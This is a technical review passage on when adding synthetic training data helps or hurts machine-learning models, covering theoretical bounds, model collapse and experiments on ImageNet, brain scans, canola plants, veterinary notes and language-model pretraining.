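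*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) proves more generally that when a generator and an estimator use the same real data, no amount of synthetic data can improve on the best precision an unbiased estimator could already reach. The paper compares this to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no detail.

That leaves two ways for synthetic data to help. The generator may have learned from other data. Ktena and colleagues' skin-image generator, for example, used unlabelled photographs from other countries. The generator may also act as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting chance patterns in a small training set. Regularisation adds some bias but reduces variance by more, so the limit on unbiased estimators doesn't apply.

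### Synthetic data as a regulariser

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, build a theory on the second idea. They presented it at AISTATS 2026, a conference on machine learning and statistics. In their framework, a model minimises a mixed loss:

(1 − *w*) × (average loss on the real examples) + *w* × (expected loss on the generator's output)

The framework uses an expected loss, which is equivalent to having unlimited synthetic data, so it leaves out the random error of a finite synthetic sample. The weight *w* stands for the share *m*/(*n* + *m*) that pooling would produce.

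They adopted this loss because standard learning theory gives an unhelpful answer. Its bounds, which guarantee that the error will not exceed some value, add a term for random error to a term for the mismatch between real and synthetic data. With a synthetic share *s*, the sum has the form *C*√((1 − *s*)/*n*) + *s* × *d*, where *C* is a constant and *d* measures the mismatch. This expression arches upwards as *s* goes from 0 to 1, so it is always lowest at one end, and the best amount of synthetic data would be either none or as much as possible. In the worked model, by contrast, the bias is squared, so a small synthetic share adds almost no error.

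Shidani and colleagues first apply their loss to kernel ridge regression, a classical method for fitting smooth curves. Ordinary ridge regression pulls the fitted curve towards zero, but their version pulls it towards the generator's curve. For very smooth problems, and leaving out constant factors, their bound on the test error is:

(*D* + *σ*²)/(*nr*²) + *r*²*D*

Here *r* is the synthetic-to-real ratio, *σ*² is the noise in the real labels, and *D* measures how far the generator's curve is from the true one. Rougher problems change the powers slightly. Raising *r* shrinks the part that comes from having few noisy labels and inflates the part that comes from the generator's faults. The bound is lowest at:

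*r* = ((*D* + *σ*²)/(*nD*))<sup>1/4</sup>

The best ratio therefore falls as the generator gets worse and as the amount of real data grows. With 16 times as much real data, it halves. The best ratio also falls in both cases in the worked model, but there it is 1/(2*nb*² − 1), which falls much faster as *n* grows.

This is the lowest point of an upper bound, and the error itself may be lowest elsewhere. With no synthetic data, the bound is infinite, because the generator is the only regulariser in the set-up. The formula's optimum therefore always includes some synthetic data, even from a terrible generator. A fairer comparison would give the real-only model an ordinary regulariser.

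Their more general theorem covers other kinds of model. In outline:

Expected error ≲ best achievable error + *w* × *ξ* × *W*(real, synthetic) + (1 − *w*) × instability

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples in one distribution would have to move to reproduce the other. *ξ* is a limit on how quickly the loss changes between nearby examples. Instability reflects how much the model's loss could change if one real training example were replaced with another. A larger synthetic weight makes the model more stable, because the replacement does not affect the synthetic part of the loss. If the generator is perfect, *W* is zero and the best synthetic weight is 1.

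The instability term shrinks very slowly for complicated data because it contains a quantity raised to the power 2/(*k* + 2), where *k* is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data can vary. If *k* is 20, halving the term requires making that quantity about 2,000 times smaller. The theorem gives a reason to expect a U-shaped curve, but its numbers are unlikely to be useful for images.

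For a cross-domain test, the bound gains a term for the old domain:

Expected error ≲ best achievable error + *w* × *ξ* × *W*(new, synthetic) + (1 − *w*) × *ξ* × *W*(new, real) + (1 − *w*) × instability

This has the same structure as the bias (1 − *s*) × *c* + *s* × *b* in the worked model. A high synthetic weight helps when the generator is closer to the new domain than the real data is. But distances are never negative, so the theorem cannot describe biases that cancel each other.

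### The brain-scan experiments

Shidani and colleagues tested the theory on brain scans from clinical trials in multiple sclerosis, where the task was to mark the lesions in each image. The scans came from two research companies, NeuroRx and MIAC, so the data covered two domains.

For the in-domain experiment, they trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on 100 NeuroRx scans (about 4,500 image slices) and measured its loss on 20 other scans. A diffusion model generated each synthetic slice from a map of the tissues and lesions the slice should contain. They varied the synthetic-to-real ratio from 0.25 to 8 and repeated each run with three random seeds.

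The loss fell and then rose, with the lowest point at a ratio of about 2. Adding more real scans instead kept lowering the loss. This is good evidence that a U-shaped loss curve can occur in a deep network on a realistic task. However, the generator had learned from the rest of the NeuroRx scans, probably a much larger set than the 100 available to the U-Net, so at least some of the early gain may have come from information in those other scans rather than from regularisation.

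They then deliberately degraded the generator's output by taking images with 50, 150 or 300 of its 600 noise-removal steps still to go. Noisier images made the U sharper and lowered the best ratio, as the theory predicts. Leftover noise is easy to control, but it differs from the mistakes that most worry users of synthetic data, such as a lesion in the wrong place. A network may also learn to treat visibly noisy images differently from clean ones.

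The cross-domain experiment used MIAC scans as the real training data and NeuroRx scans as the test data. Adding synthetic slices from the finished generator improved results considerably, but adding more real MIAC scans could work better than adding slices taken 300 steps early. Both results fit the theorem. However, the generator had again been trained on NeuroRx, the test domain. The experiment therefore shows that a generator can carry information about a new domain into the training set, but not that synthetic variety prepares a model for a domain the generator was not trained on.

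A smaller experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with only 500 real training images. Adding synthetic images from a good generator kept raising accuracy, while images from noisier generators raised it less or lowered it. The worked model predicts no U when *nb*² is small, which matches the result with the good generator. However, the description of the data contains a mistake. It states that the generator learned from 50,000 images that the classifier never saw, but also that the generator's and classifier's images all came from a training set of 50,000. The generator may therefore have seen some of the classifier's training or validation images.

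The theory might give the best ratio without trial and error, which took about 222 hours of GPU time for the brain scans. The evidence for this is weak, because the formula's result depends on the units of the pixel values, which cannot affect which mix of data is best. With the pixel values on their original scale, the formula gave a ratio of 1.958, very close to the observed 2. After the usual step of rescaling the images to a variance of 1, it gave 0.12.

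Part of the problem is that *σ*² in the formula stands for label noise, but Shidani and colleagues used the variance of the images instead. They list the sensitivity to variance as a limitation. The formula also leaves out constant factors, so it can show how the best ratio changes but not what it is. Their rule of thumb, one to two synthetic examples per real one, rests mainly on the brain scans and on plots of the bound, and is a poor guide for a project with plentiful real data.

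### When real data alone is best

An older result goes further and gives a point at which biased data should get no weight. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) studied how to combine a few labelled examples from the domain of interest with many from another domain. Their theory is not specific to synthetic data, but it applies if synthetic data is treated as the other domain.

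Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on a classifier's extra error depends on:

√*d* × √((1 − *w*)²/*n* + *w*²/*m*) + *w* × *A*

Here *d* measures the complexity of the classifier, and *A* measures the mismatch between the domains. The expression under the second square root is the variance from the weighted average above. With unlimited synthetic data, the bound becomes a straight line in *w*, from √(*d*/*n*) with only real data to *A* with only synthetic data. If *n* is greater than *d*/*A*², the bound is lowest with real data alone.

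Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of complexity 1,601 and a mismatch of 0.715, which put the threshold at about 3,130 real examples. Above that threshold, the bound is lowest when training uses no data from the other domain, even if unlimited data is available there. With fewer real examples, a small amount of data from the other domain may still not be worth using.

This seems to contradict Jain and colleagues, who found that a small weight on biased data always helps. Their model squares the bias, so a small weight adds almost no error. Ben-David and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which even a small weight increases classification errors proportionally. In practice, the two results have similar implications when real data is plentiful, because the remaining gain in the squared-error model is so small.

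Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory with simple linear classifiers that labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Clothing was the domain of interest, and books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics were the other domains. The error had the same bowl shape as the bound when plotted against the weight. More distant domains produced higher errors, and the best weight shifted towards clothing reviews as their number grew. The bound was far too loose to predict the errors themselves. For books and DVDs, the mismatch alone exceeded 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss.

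They measure mismatch by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, and the more easily it succeeds, the greater the mismatch. The same method could be a useful check on a generator. This check needs no labels, so it cannot detect wrong ones. A generator that produced perfectly realistic gestures under the wrong names would pass and still do harm. *A* also includes the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both domains, and estimating that requires labelled data from the domain of interest.

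### A fixed synthetic share in a growing dataset

So far the real data has stayed fixed while the synthetic data grew. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study the case where both grow and the synthetic share stays the same, as might happen when a developer collects more and more text from a web that contains AI output. They use "model collapse" to mean harm after a single round of training, although the term usually implies repeated rounds.

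They study linear regression in which real and synthetic examples have the same kind of inputs but follow different labelling rules. When there are many more examples than parameters, the test error is approximately:

*σ*²*d*/*N* + *s*²*c*²

*N* is the total number of examples, *d* the number of parameters, *σ*² the noise in the labels and *c*² the average squared difference between the two labelling rules. The formula has the same form as the worked model. As *N* grows, the random error vanishes but *s*²*c*² remains, so more data eventually stops helping.

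According to the abstract, even 1% synthetic data can cause this collapse. This is correct, but the theorem concerns the limit of very large datasets, so it gives no reason to expect a visible loss from a small synthetic share in a small project. In the worked model with *b* = 0.2, a 1% share adds a squared bias of 0.000004, which is smaller than the random error until the pool contains 250,000 measurements. If the share stays fixed, the error levels off as data is added but never rises.

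Dohmatob and colleagues also concluded that giving synthetic data less weight does not prevent collapse, because the best weight shrinks towards zero as data becomes plentiful. Jain and colleagues' formula gives the same limit. The two papers seem to disagree because Jain and colleagues emphasise the gain while real data is scarce, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise that it disappears.

The earlier analysis assumes that training finds the exact solution, but neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the model in small steps using a few examples at a time. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that, for linear regression, SGD leads to an error floor of the same form, proportional to the squared synthetic share times the squared mismatch. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so the floor is a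 feature of the problem and not the result of a loose upper bound.

### Where the golden ratio comes from

*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) derives exact weights for mixing real and synthetic labels. In one of its settings, real labels should get a weight of about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and synthetic labels the remaining 0.382.

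Garg and colleagues study linear models that have more parameters than training examples and fit their training labels exactly. In each round of training, researchers collect fresh real labels for the same inputs, and the previous round's model supplies synthetic labels. A new model then learns from a weighted average of the two.

A short calculation gives the number. Let *V* be the model's long-run variance, relative to training on one round of real labels alone. If synthetic labels have weight *w*, the fresh real labels contribute (1 − *w*)² to the next round's variance. The synthetic labels contribute *w*²(*V* + 1), because they carry the previous model's variance plus new noise. In the long run the variance stays the same from round to round, so *V* = (1 − *w*)² + *w*²(*V* + 1), which gives:

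*V* = (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)/(1 − *w*²)

With no synthetic labels, *V* is 1. It falls to a minimum of 0.618 at *w* = 0.382, then rises back to 1 at *w* = 2/3. With only synthetic labels, *V* grows without limit, which is what model collapse usually means.

Synthetic labels help here because the previous model retains information from the real labels of earlier rounds. When Garg and colleagues reused the original labels instead of supplying fresh ones, the best weight on real data became 1. The limit on information applies again, since a model that has learned only from the current data can't add information to it.

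The exact figure also depends on the type of model. With ridge regression, the best weight on real labels can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and it is higher when the signal is strong compared with the noise. Neither result applies directly to unfiltered mixing, because the synthetic labels in this loop come from the model itself and lack the separate, persistent fault that *b* represents in the worked model. If the generator has such a fault, a synthetic weight of 0.382 could be far too high.

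### How well the theory fits deep networks

The worked model exaggerates the harm from biased synthetic data in one respect, because it fits a single average to both real and synthetic data, whereas a deep network can give different answers to different inputs. If a generator produces images of butterflies for the dog breed "papillon", a large network might learn that both butterflies and small spaniels belong to that class, and still classify real dogs correctly. The damage should be greater when wrongly labelled examples resemble real ones from another class, as with the gestures that RF-Diffusion confuses.

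It is unclear whether greater flexibility helps overall. Dohmatob and colleagues approximate neural networks by passing the inputs through a fixed random layer and training only the final layer. In this approximation, larger models usually suffer more from poor synthetic data. But the effect can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples, as many deep networks do.

Experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues partly support the theory. Small networks trained on handwritten digits stopped improving when a fixed share of the training labels was synthetic, and wider networks did worse than narrow ones when all the labels were synthetic. With GPT-2, an early language model, a moderate share of synthetic stories slowed improvement. The researchers expected improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not run far enough to show that.

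Other assumptions fit less well. Shidani and colleagues' general theorem assumes that training finds the model with the lowest possible mixed loss, which deep-network training does not guarantee. It also assumes that the loss has a single well-defined minimum for each prediction and that the model's output changes smoothly with its input. None of these theories describes the training schedule. If a run makes a fixed number of passes through the data, for example, adding synthetic examples lengthens training, which may itself improve accuracy.

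*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) tests the theory on deep image classifiers while controlling for some of these problems. Its generators were trained only on the classifier's own training images, so they had no outside information to add. Synthetic images helped most when the mismatch was small and the classifier had room to improve, and they helped little or did harm when the mismatch was large. On every dataset except Fashion-MNIST, generators with a larger measured mismatch tended to help less. On the CIFAR datasets, the most accurate network gained the least.

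These trends agree with the simple bias-variance picture. But with the same number of training steps, ordinary augmentation of the real images achieved most of the largest gains. The paper uses its error bound only to interpret trends, not to predict whether synthetic data will raise or lower accuracy in a particular case.

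## Experiments that add more synthetic data and test on ordinary real data

The theory predicts that accuracy on ordinary real data will often peak at some synthetic-to-real ratio and then fall. The peak should come earlier when the generator is poor or when real data are plentiful. Researchers can test this by training the same model several times with increasing amounts of synthetic data and testing each version on held-out real data. But adding synthetic data usually changes other things too. It may lengthen training, displace real examples or alter the balance of labels, and each of these can shift or hide the peak.

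### ImageNet: a peak at equal volume

In the best-known of these experiments, *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues added synthetic images to ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. They took Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model already trained on a large general collection, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet's training photographs so that its output would match the ImageNet classes. They then kept all the real photographs and added up to nine times as many synthetic images, made at two sizes. The table shows how often a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified real validation photographs.

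| Synthetic-to-real ratio | Accuracy with 256-pixel images | Accuracy with 1,024-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.39% | 76.39% |
| 1 | 77.61% | 78.12% |
| 2 | 77.16% | 77.48% |
| 3 | 76.52% | 76.75% |
| 4 | 76.09% | 76.34% |
| 6 | 75.44% | 75.49% |
| 9 | 75.04% | 73.70% |

Accuracy peaked at a synthetic-to-real ratio of 1 and fell below the real-only level at about 4. For the larger images, the drop below that level was within the margin of error at 4 but clear at 5. Azizi and colleagues write that the benefit remains significant up to four or five times the size of the real training set, which overstates the benefit shown in their own figures.

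The lowest ratio tested was 1, so the true peak may lie below it. In the worked model of a pooled average, synthetic data starts to do net harm at twice the best share. Accuracy here broke even at a ratio of about 3.5, or a synthetic share of 78%, so the model would put the best share at 39%, a ratio of about 0.6. The model is too simple to take that number literally, but the sweep doesn't rule it out.

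Training also took longer as the volume grew, because the classifier always made 130 passes through its data. At a ratio of 9, it took ten times as many training steps as with real data alone, but it saw each real photograph just as often. The decline therefore can't be due to too little training or less exposure to real images. The real photographs' share of the loss did fall, to one tenth at a ratio of 9, so over-reliance on synthetic data is the most natural explanation. Azizi and colleagues also suspect a bias in the generator.

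When the real and synthetic images were both 64 pixels, accuracy kept rising up to a ratio of 9. Azizi and colleagues suggest that small images carry less information, which leaves more room for synthetic ones to help. This fits the theory, in which a model with more random error to remove can tolerate more bias.

The difference between the two larger sizes is harder to explain. In the usual check, a classifier trained only on the 1,024-pixel images scored 69.2% on real photographs, compared with 65.0% for the 256-pixel images and 73.1% for real ones. The 1,024-pixel images also raised accuracy more at a ratio of 1. Yet at a ratio of 9 they lowered it twice as much, even though the classifier shrank both kinds to the same size. In the worked model, by contrast, a generator with a smaller bias does less harm at every ratio. One possible cause is the generator's last stage, which enlarged the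 images to 1,024 pixels. Azizi and colleagues did not fine-tune that stage on ImageNet, but they did not test whether this was the cause. A good score for synthetic data at equal volume doesn't guarantee that much larger volumes won't lower accuracy.

Azizi and colleagues also tried a ratio of 1 with 12 network configurations. All 12 improved, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, and the networks that were already most accurate tended to gain less. They tested the full range of ratios only on ResNet-50, so it is unknown whether synthetic data would have started to lower the accuracy of stronger networks at a lower ratio.

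Generators newer than Imagen aren't necessarily better for this purpose. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on synthetic images alone. Accuracy on real ImageNet photographs was 45.5% with training images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only 9.9% with images from the much newer Qwen generator. The classifier trained on Qwen images scored 97.9% on new Qwen images, so it had learned its training data well. The Qwen images within each class were probably too similar, which made the classes easy to tell apart but didn't expose the classifier to the variety in real photographs.

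### Holding the synthetic share fixed

A second ImageNet study appeared to remove the decline. In the sweep by Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune*, accuracy improved until there were six synthetic images for every real one, then stayed about level up to a ratio of 10. Their ResNet-50 reached 79.3%, compared with 76.7% for real data alone. Several things differed from the earlier experiment:

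- The generator was an off-the-shelf diffusion model that they did not fine-tune on ImageNet.
- A language model resolved ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and wrote 600 scene descriptions per class, with different objects, backgrounds, lighting and camera angles. Half of the images also imitated one of 60 artistic styles.
- Each training batch was about half real and half synthetic, whatever the total number of synthetic images.
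- Errors on synthetic images counted for 0.6 as much as errors on real ones.
- The ResNets used separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image, so that the statistics of synthetic images would not distort the processing of real ones.

Yu and colleagues blame the earlier decline on fine-tuning, which in their view made the images too similar to one another and to ImageNet. They could not test this directly because they had no access to Imagen or the fine-tuned version. Their evidence is a visual comparison with the sample images in the earlier paper.

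The balanced batches are a simpler explanation. Half of each batch was synthetic, with a weight of 0.6, so synthetic images supplied about 37.5% of the loss at every volume, whereas their share rose to 90% in the earlier sweep. With a fixed weight, the worked model predicts the curve that Yu and colleagues found, because the bias stays constant while the random error shrinks.

The study's own tests give some support to both accounts. At a ratio of about 2, raising the synthetic part of each batch from 50% to 70% began to lower accuracy, but changing the weight of 0.6 made little difference unless it became very small. Varied prompts beat the plain prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name, by a margin that grew as the number of synthetic images rose from 1.2 million to 6 million. Separate normalisation added about half a point. The tests did not include a sweep that kept the varied prompts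 and let the synthetic share of the loss grow with volume, so the study shows that the changes together prevent the decline, but not how much each one contributed.

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence in the same paper on how the amount of real data matters. In each experiment, they kept only some of the real photographs and added 2.4 million synthetic images.

| Real images per class | Approximate ratio | Accuracy, real only | Accuracy, real plus synthetic | Gain (points) |
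|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 47.8% | 61.0% | 13.1 |
| 200 | 12 | 58.8% | 65.2% | 6.4 |
| 500 | 5 | 68.0% | 73.1% | 5.1 |
| All (about 1,280) | 2 | 76.7% | 78.9% | 2.2 |

The largest gain came at the highest ratio because real data were scarcest there. The same pattern appeared within a single training set in a related experiment, where some classes had many real photographs and others had few. ResNet-50 gained about 6 points on the rare classes and 2 on the common ones. Some of that difference may come from better class balance, since the synthetic images also evened out the number of images per class.

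### Counting branches, where no label is wrong

Unfiltered data can do harm even when its labels are correct, although wrong labels are an obvious possible cause. Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026), in *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, trained a network to count the branches on photographs of canola plants. They generated the synthetic plants with an L-system, a set of rules that grows a virtual plant step by step. The exact number of branches on each virtual plant is known, so every synthetic label is correct.

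The experiment kept the real training set at 400 images and tried thirty ratios of synthetic to real images, from 0 to 29. With real images alone, the count was off by 1.069 branches on average. The lowest error was 0.988, at a ratio of 7. Error was nearly flat from 7 to 18, so the exact position of the minimum means little. Past 22, the error was higher than with real images alone.

The error curve is U-shaped, with five runs at each point, but its proportions differ from those of the worked model. In that model, break-even at a ratio of 22 would put the best ratio at about 1, whereas here the improvement only became clear from a ratio of 5 onwards. A network that must learn what a branch looks like may need several thousand simulated plants before they help much, while estimating an average has no such requirement.

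The simulated plants also had a different mix of branch counts from the real ones. As more simulated plants were added, the network increasingly learned which counts were common in the simulator. Darvishpour and colleagues examined this by choosing synthetic images to match a target mix of branch counts, using far more images than had been safe in the sweep.

| Synthetic images | Ratio | Mix of branch counts | Average error |
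|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1.069 |
| 2,800 | 7 | The simulator's own | 0.988 |
| 18,000 | 45 | Uniform | 1.700 |
| 18,000 | 45 | Same as real plants | 0.942 |
| 18,000 | 45 | 90% of the way from uniform to real | 0.927 |
| 36,000 | 90 | 90% of the way from uniform to real | 1.211 |

With a well-matched mix, a ratio of 45 gave a lower error than any result in the original sweep, so the limit of 22 was specific to one mix of labels. But doubling the number of synthetic images without changing the mix raised the error from 0.927 to 1.211, well above the error with real data alone, so there was still a limit between 45 and 90. Since the labels were correct and their mix was close to the real one, the remaining fault was probably in how the simulated plants looked.

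The result for the real mix needs some caution because Darvishpour and colleagues calculated the target from all 788 real images, including the 288 in the test set. The matched runs therefore had a little information about the test answers, although the training images alone would probably have given a similar target. Small differences between mixes are also unreliable. A second experiment repeated the real mix as the starting point for another method and got 0.955 instead of 0.942, so the advantage of 0.927 over 0.942 could be chance, but the rise to 1.211 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

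The ratio of synthetic to real data that lowers accuracy varies widely across studies. It was about 4 for ImageNet and above 45 for canola with matched labels, while the Widar wireless classifier had already lost accuracy at 0.5 and the brain-scan network did best at about 2. Because the tasks differ in nearly every respect, these ratios can't be used to rank the generators by quality, but their spread makes a single best ratio for all tasks implausible.

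### Peaks that may not be real

Some reported peaks are much weaker evidence. *Deep Learning-Based Tracking and Lineage Reconstruction of Ligament Breakup* (2026) trained a detector on 250 real images of threads of liquid breaking apart. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, rose from 0.770 to 0.858 with 250 synthetic images. It was 0.856 with 500 and 0.849 with 1,000. The paper recommends stopping at 250 to 500, but the decline from 0.858 to 0.849 could easily be noise because the test set had only 37 images. The largest training set still did far better than real data alone, so the result is more convincing as evidence that the gains level off early.

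In other cases the quality of the data falls as its volume grows. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026) trained classifiers for rare childhood diseases only on synthetic images. Accuracy typically peaked at 6,000 to 8,000 images and often fell at 10,000. The researchers had ranked the images by similarity and added the best first, so the last 2,000 were the least representative. The drop may therefore be due to the lower quality of those images rather than the larger volume. A test of volume should draw every batch at random from the same pool.

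*Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026) reports a decline on medical tasks with less of this problem. Adding 23% or 45% synthetic data usually left performance near the real-only baseline, while adding 68% or 91% tended to lower it, though the pattern varied between models and datasets. At 45%, preparing the data with the paper's own method, Profile2Gen, limited the loss, which again suggests that how much synthetic data is harmful depends on the quality of the examples.

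### Doubling the data used for pretraining

Synthetic data can do harm even if the final stage of training uses only real data. In *Diffusion-Based Synthetic Data Pretraining for Enhancing Activity Recognition*, Riveros, Vega-Oliveros and colleagues (2026) used smartwatch recordings to recognise when people were eating, drinking or doing something else. They first trained most of the network on synthetic recordings from a diffusion model, then trained the whole network on real recordings at a low learning rate so that it would adapt gradually.

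The measure was balanced accuracy, which gives the three classes equal importance although eating and drinking were rarer than everything else.

| Synthetic pretraining data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8655 |
| *N* recordings for each of eating and drinking | 0.9055 |
| 2*N* recordings for each of eating and drinking | 0.8338 |

Doubling the synthetic data turned a gain of 4 points into a loss of 3. Synthetic examples did not contribute to the training loss in the final stage, so the usual explanation of over-reliance doesn't apply directly. Riveros and colleagues suggest that the network learned patterns specific to synthetic recordings from the larger set, and that fine-tuning did not undo them. This is plausible, but they did not examine what the network had learned. More pretraining data may also have meant more training steps on synthetic recordings, and a shorter run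 on the larger set might have avoided the drop.

The size of the drop is uncertain too. The score of 0.9055 was the best of 16 network designs, and the same test data appear to have been used both to choose that design and to score it, which would inflate the smaller dataset's result. The next-best designs scored about 0.90, so this selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap to 0.8338. But Riveros and colleagues report only two volumes and no repeat runs, too little to show at what volume the score peaks.

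Their test was also harder than an ordinary in-domain test because nobody in the test set appeared in the training set, although all 90 participants followed the same procedure. The result shows that more synthetic data can hurt recognition of new people from the same study, but it doesn't tell us what would have happened with new recordings of people in the training set.

### Separating volume from the length of training

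Text experiments make it easier to separate these effects. In *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, Brundage (2026) trained models to find names, places, dates and other identifiers in vets' notes so that software could remove them. A language model wrote synthetic notes with placeholders, and a program filled in invented identifiers and recorded their positions, so the labels were exact, as with the canola simulator. The main measure was leakage, the proportion of real test notes in which the model missed at least one identifier.

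Brundage increased the synthetic share in three different ways.

| What stayed fixed | Effect of a rising synthetic share |
|---|---|
| All 1,249 real notes and the number of passes through the data | Leakage fell from 6.3% to 4.0% for the model PetBERT |
| The number of training steps | A moderate share did about as well as repeating real notes, but a high share did worse |
| The total number of notes | Leakage rose steadily as synthetic notes replaced real ones |

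Most of the apparent gain from synthetic notes came from longer training. Under the second method, the model trained for equally long on real notes alone, by seeing them more often, and did as well as with a moderate share of synthetic notes. Judged by the first method alone, synthetic data looks helpful even at a ratio of about 8.

In any sweep with a fixed number of passes, including the ImageNet one, a rise in accuracy could therefore come from the synthetic data or from the extra training. A drop is better evidence of harm, since it occurs despite the extra training.

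The synthetic notes differed from real ones in ways that generating more of them could not correct. Their median length was 36 words, compared with 57 for real notes, although the instructions had asked for similar lengths. Every synthetic note with an identifier included a person's name, compared with 76% of real ones. None repeated an identifier, whereas about 15% of real ones did. The bias *b* in the worked model represents persistent differences of this kind, which occurred here even though no label was wrong.

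### Replacing human examples at a fixed total

Brundage's third method is common in language research, where the question is often whether generated text can save the cost of human work. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) studied this with eight datasets, four for checking whether a passage supports a claim and four for answering questions about a passage. They used the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo to write new claims or questions about the same passages, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, on training sets of constant size with an increasing share of synthetic data.

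Performance fell only slightly until 90% of the examples were synthetic, then fell sharply. A training set of 5,000 examples that included 125 human ones reliably beat a purely synthetic set of the same size. The pattern held with a different generator, a different fine-tuned model and another style of prompt, though results were noisier with 1,000 examples.

The worked model does not predict the sudden drop, because its squared bias rises smoothly with the synthetic share, even in the last few per cent. A flexible model may instead learn the underlying skill from synthetic examples and use a few human ones to learn how real questions and answers look. Synthetic questions and answers tended to be longer than human ones and copied more wording from the passage, differences that human examples could correct. Ashok and May compared the errors of the two kinds of model but found no clear pattern,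 so this explanation is a guess.

*Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) found a similar curve when training a bubble detector on 2,240 images in total. Accuracy hardly changed with up to 25% synthetic images and was still at least 99.17% with 75%, but it fell markedly with synthetic images alone. The synthetic images had passed quality checks, so the study did not test unfiltered data. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* appears to be an exception. It replaced real images with synthetic ones in steps of 10% for leukaemia classifiers, and accuracy on real patients stayed stable as the synthetic share rose.

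How much real data can be replaced probably depends on how many real examples remain. Ten per cent of 5,000 is 500 human examples. In Brundage's experiment, 10% was at most about 125 real notes, and only about 36 of those would have contained an identifier. That may be why leakage rose steadily there instead of staying nearly flat.

Ashok and May also looked at how many extra synthetic examples it takes to match the improvement from adding 200 human examples to a purely synthetic set. On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it took more than 17,000. At that rate, a human example is worth buying if it costs less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. (Ashok and May give the threshold as 73 but state the comparison the wrong way round.) For one collection of questions about fairy tales, the estimate was around 200,000, but that figure comes from extending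 a fitted curve far beyond the data, and they advise against taking it literally.

When no label was requested, about 90% of the claims GPT-3.5-Turbo generated were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the real datasets. Ashok and May corrected this imbalance by requesting a label for each claim, which favored the synthetic data. The canola results suggest that the decline could have begun much earlier without this correction.

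These experiments replaced human data instead of adding to it, so some decline was likely even with a good generator. It is more surprising that the decline stayed small for so long.

### Generated text in language-model training

Fine-tuning uses thousands of examples, while pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge body of text, uses billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models to study synthetic text at this stage in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 200 billion tokens.

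The real data were unfiltered web pages. A 7-billion-parameter language model produced the synthetic text in two ways. It rephrased web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and it wrote new textbook chapters about topics drawn from the web. Kang and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed in each comparison, so a higher synthetic share meant less web text. They judged each model by its loss on held-out text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

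For models with 1 billion parameters, the type of text mattered greatly:

- A mix with 33% textbook-style text did better than web text alone once the total passed about 20 billion tokens.
- A mix with 67% textbook-style text did worse than web text alone, and textbooks alone did notably worse.
- For rephrased text, mixes with 33% and 67% performed about equally well, and both beat rephrased text alone.

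Rephrased text probably works at a higher share because each passage starts from a real page and keeps much of its content. A textbook chapter starts from only a few keywords, so the generator supplies nearly everything, including its own errors and habits. The study didn't measure affinity, but we would expect this result if rephrasing produces a smaller bias.

A finer search used about 400 more models, with synthetic shares of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% and 100%. The best share was always below 50% and settled at about 30% for rephrased text. The 30% figure must be interpolated, because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. For textbook-style text, the best share was often below 5% with small models and small amounts of data, and it grew with scale.

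The growth is hard to reconcile with the simplest theory, in which the best synthetic share falls as real data become plentiful. Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis also predicts that a model trained with a fixed synthetic share should eventually improve less than it would on real data. Kang and colleagues estimated instead that, with unlimited data and model size, nearly every mix would reach a lower loss than web text alone.

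The likely reason is that the test text came from a different source than the training text. Kang and colleagues tested on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English text, while the real training data were unfiltered web pages. The web text was therefore biased relative to the test text, and adding cleaner synthetic text could reduce that bias, as in the worked model's cross-domain case. Word frequencies don't support this explanation, since the web text was closest to the test text by that measure. But word frequencies barely measure whether a passage is coherent or well written.

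Other results suggest caution in using 30% as a general rule. In larger models, the advantage of adding 33% textbook-style text seemed to shrink, and a 67% share of rephrased text became slightly worse than 33%. The largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters, and the longer-range forecasts come from fitted curves. Among the generators, the 8-billion-parameter model produced more useful text than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one brought no further improvement and was worse at rephrasing pages as clear prose.

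### Why 160 medical studies cannot settle the question

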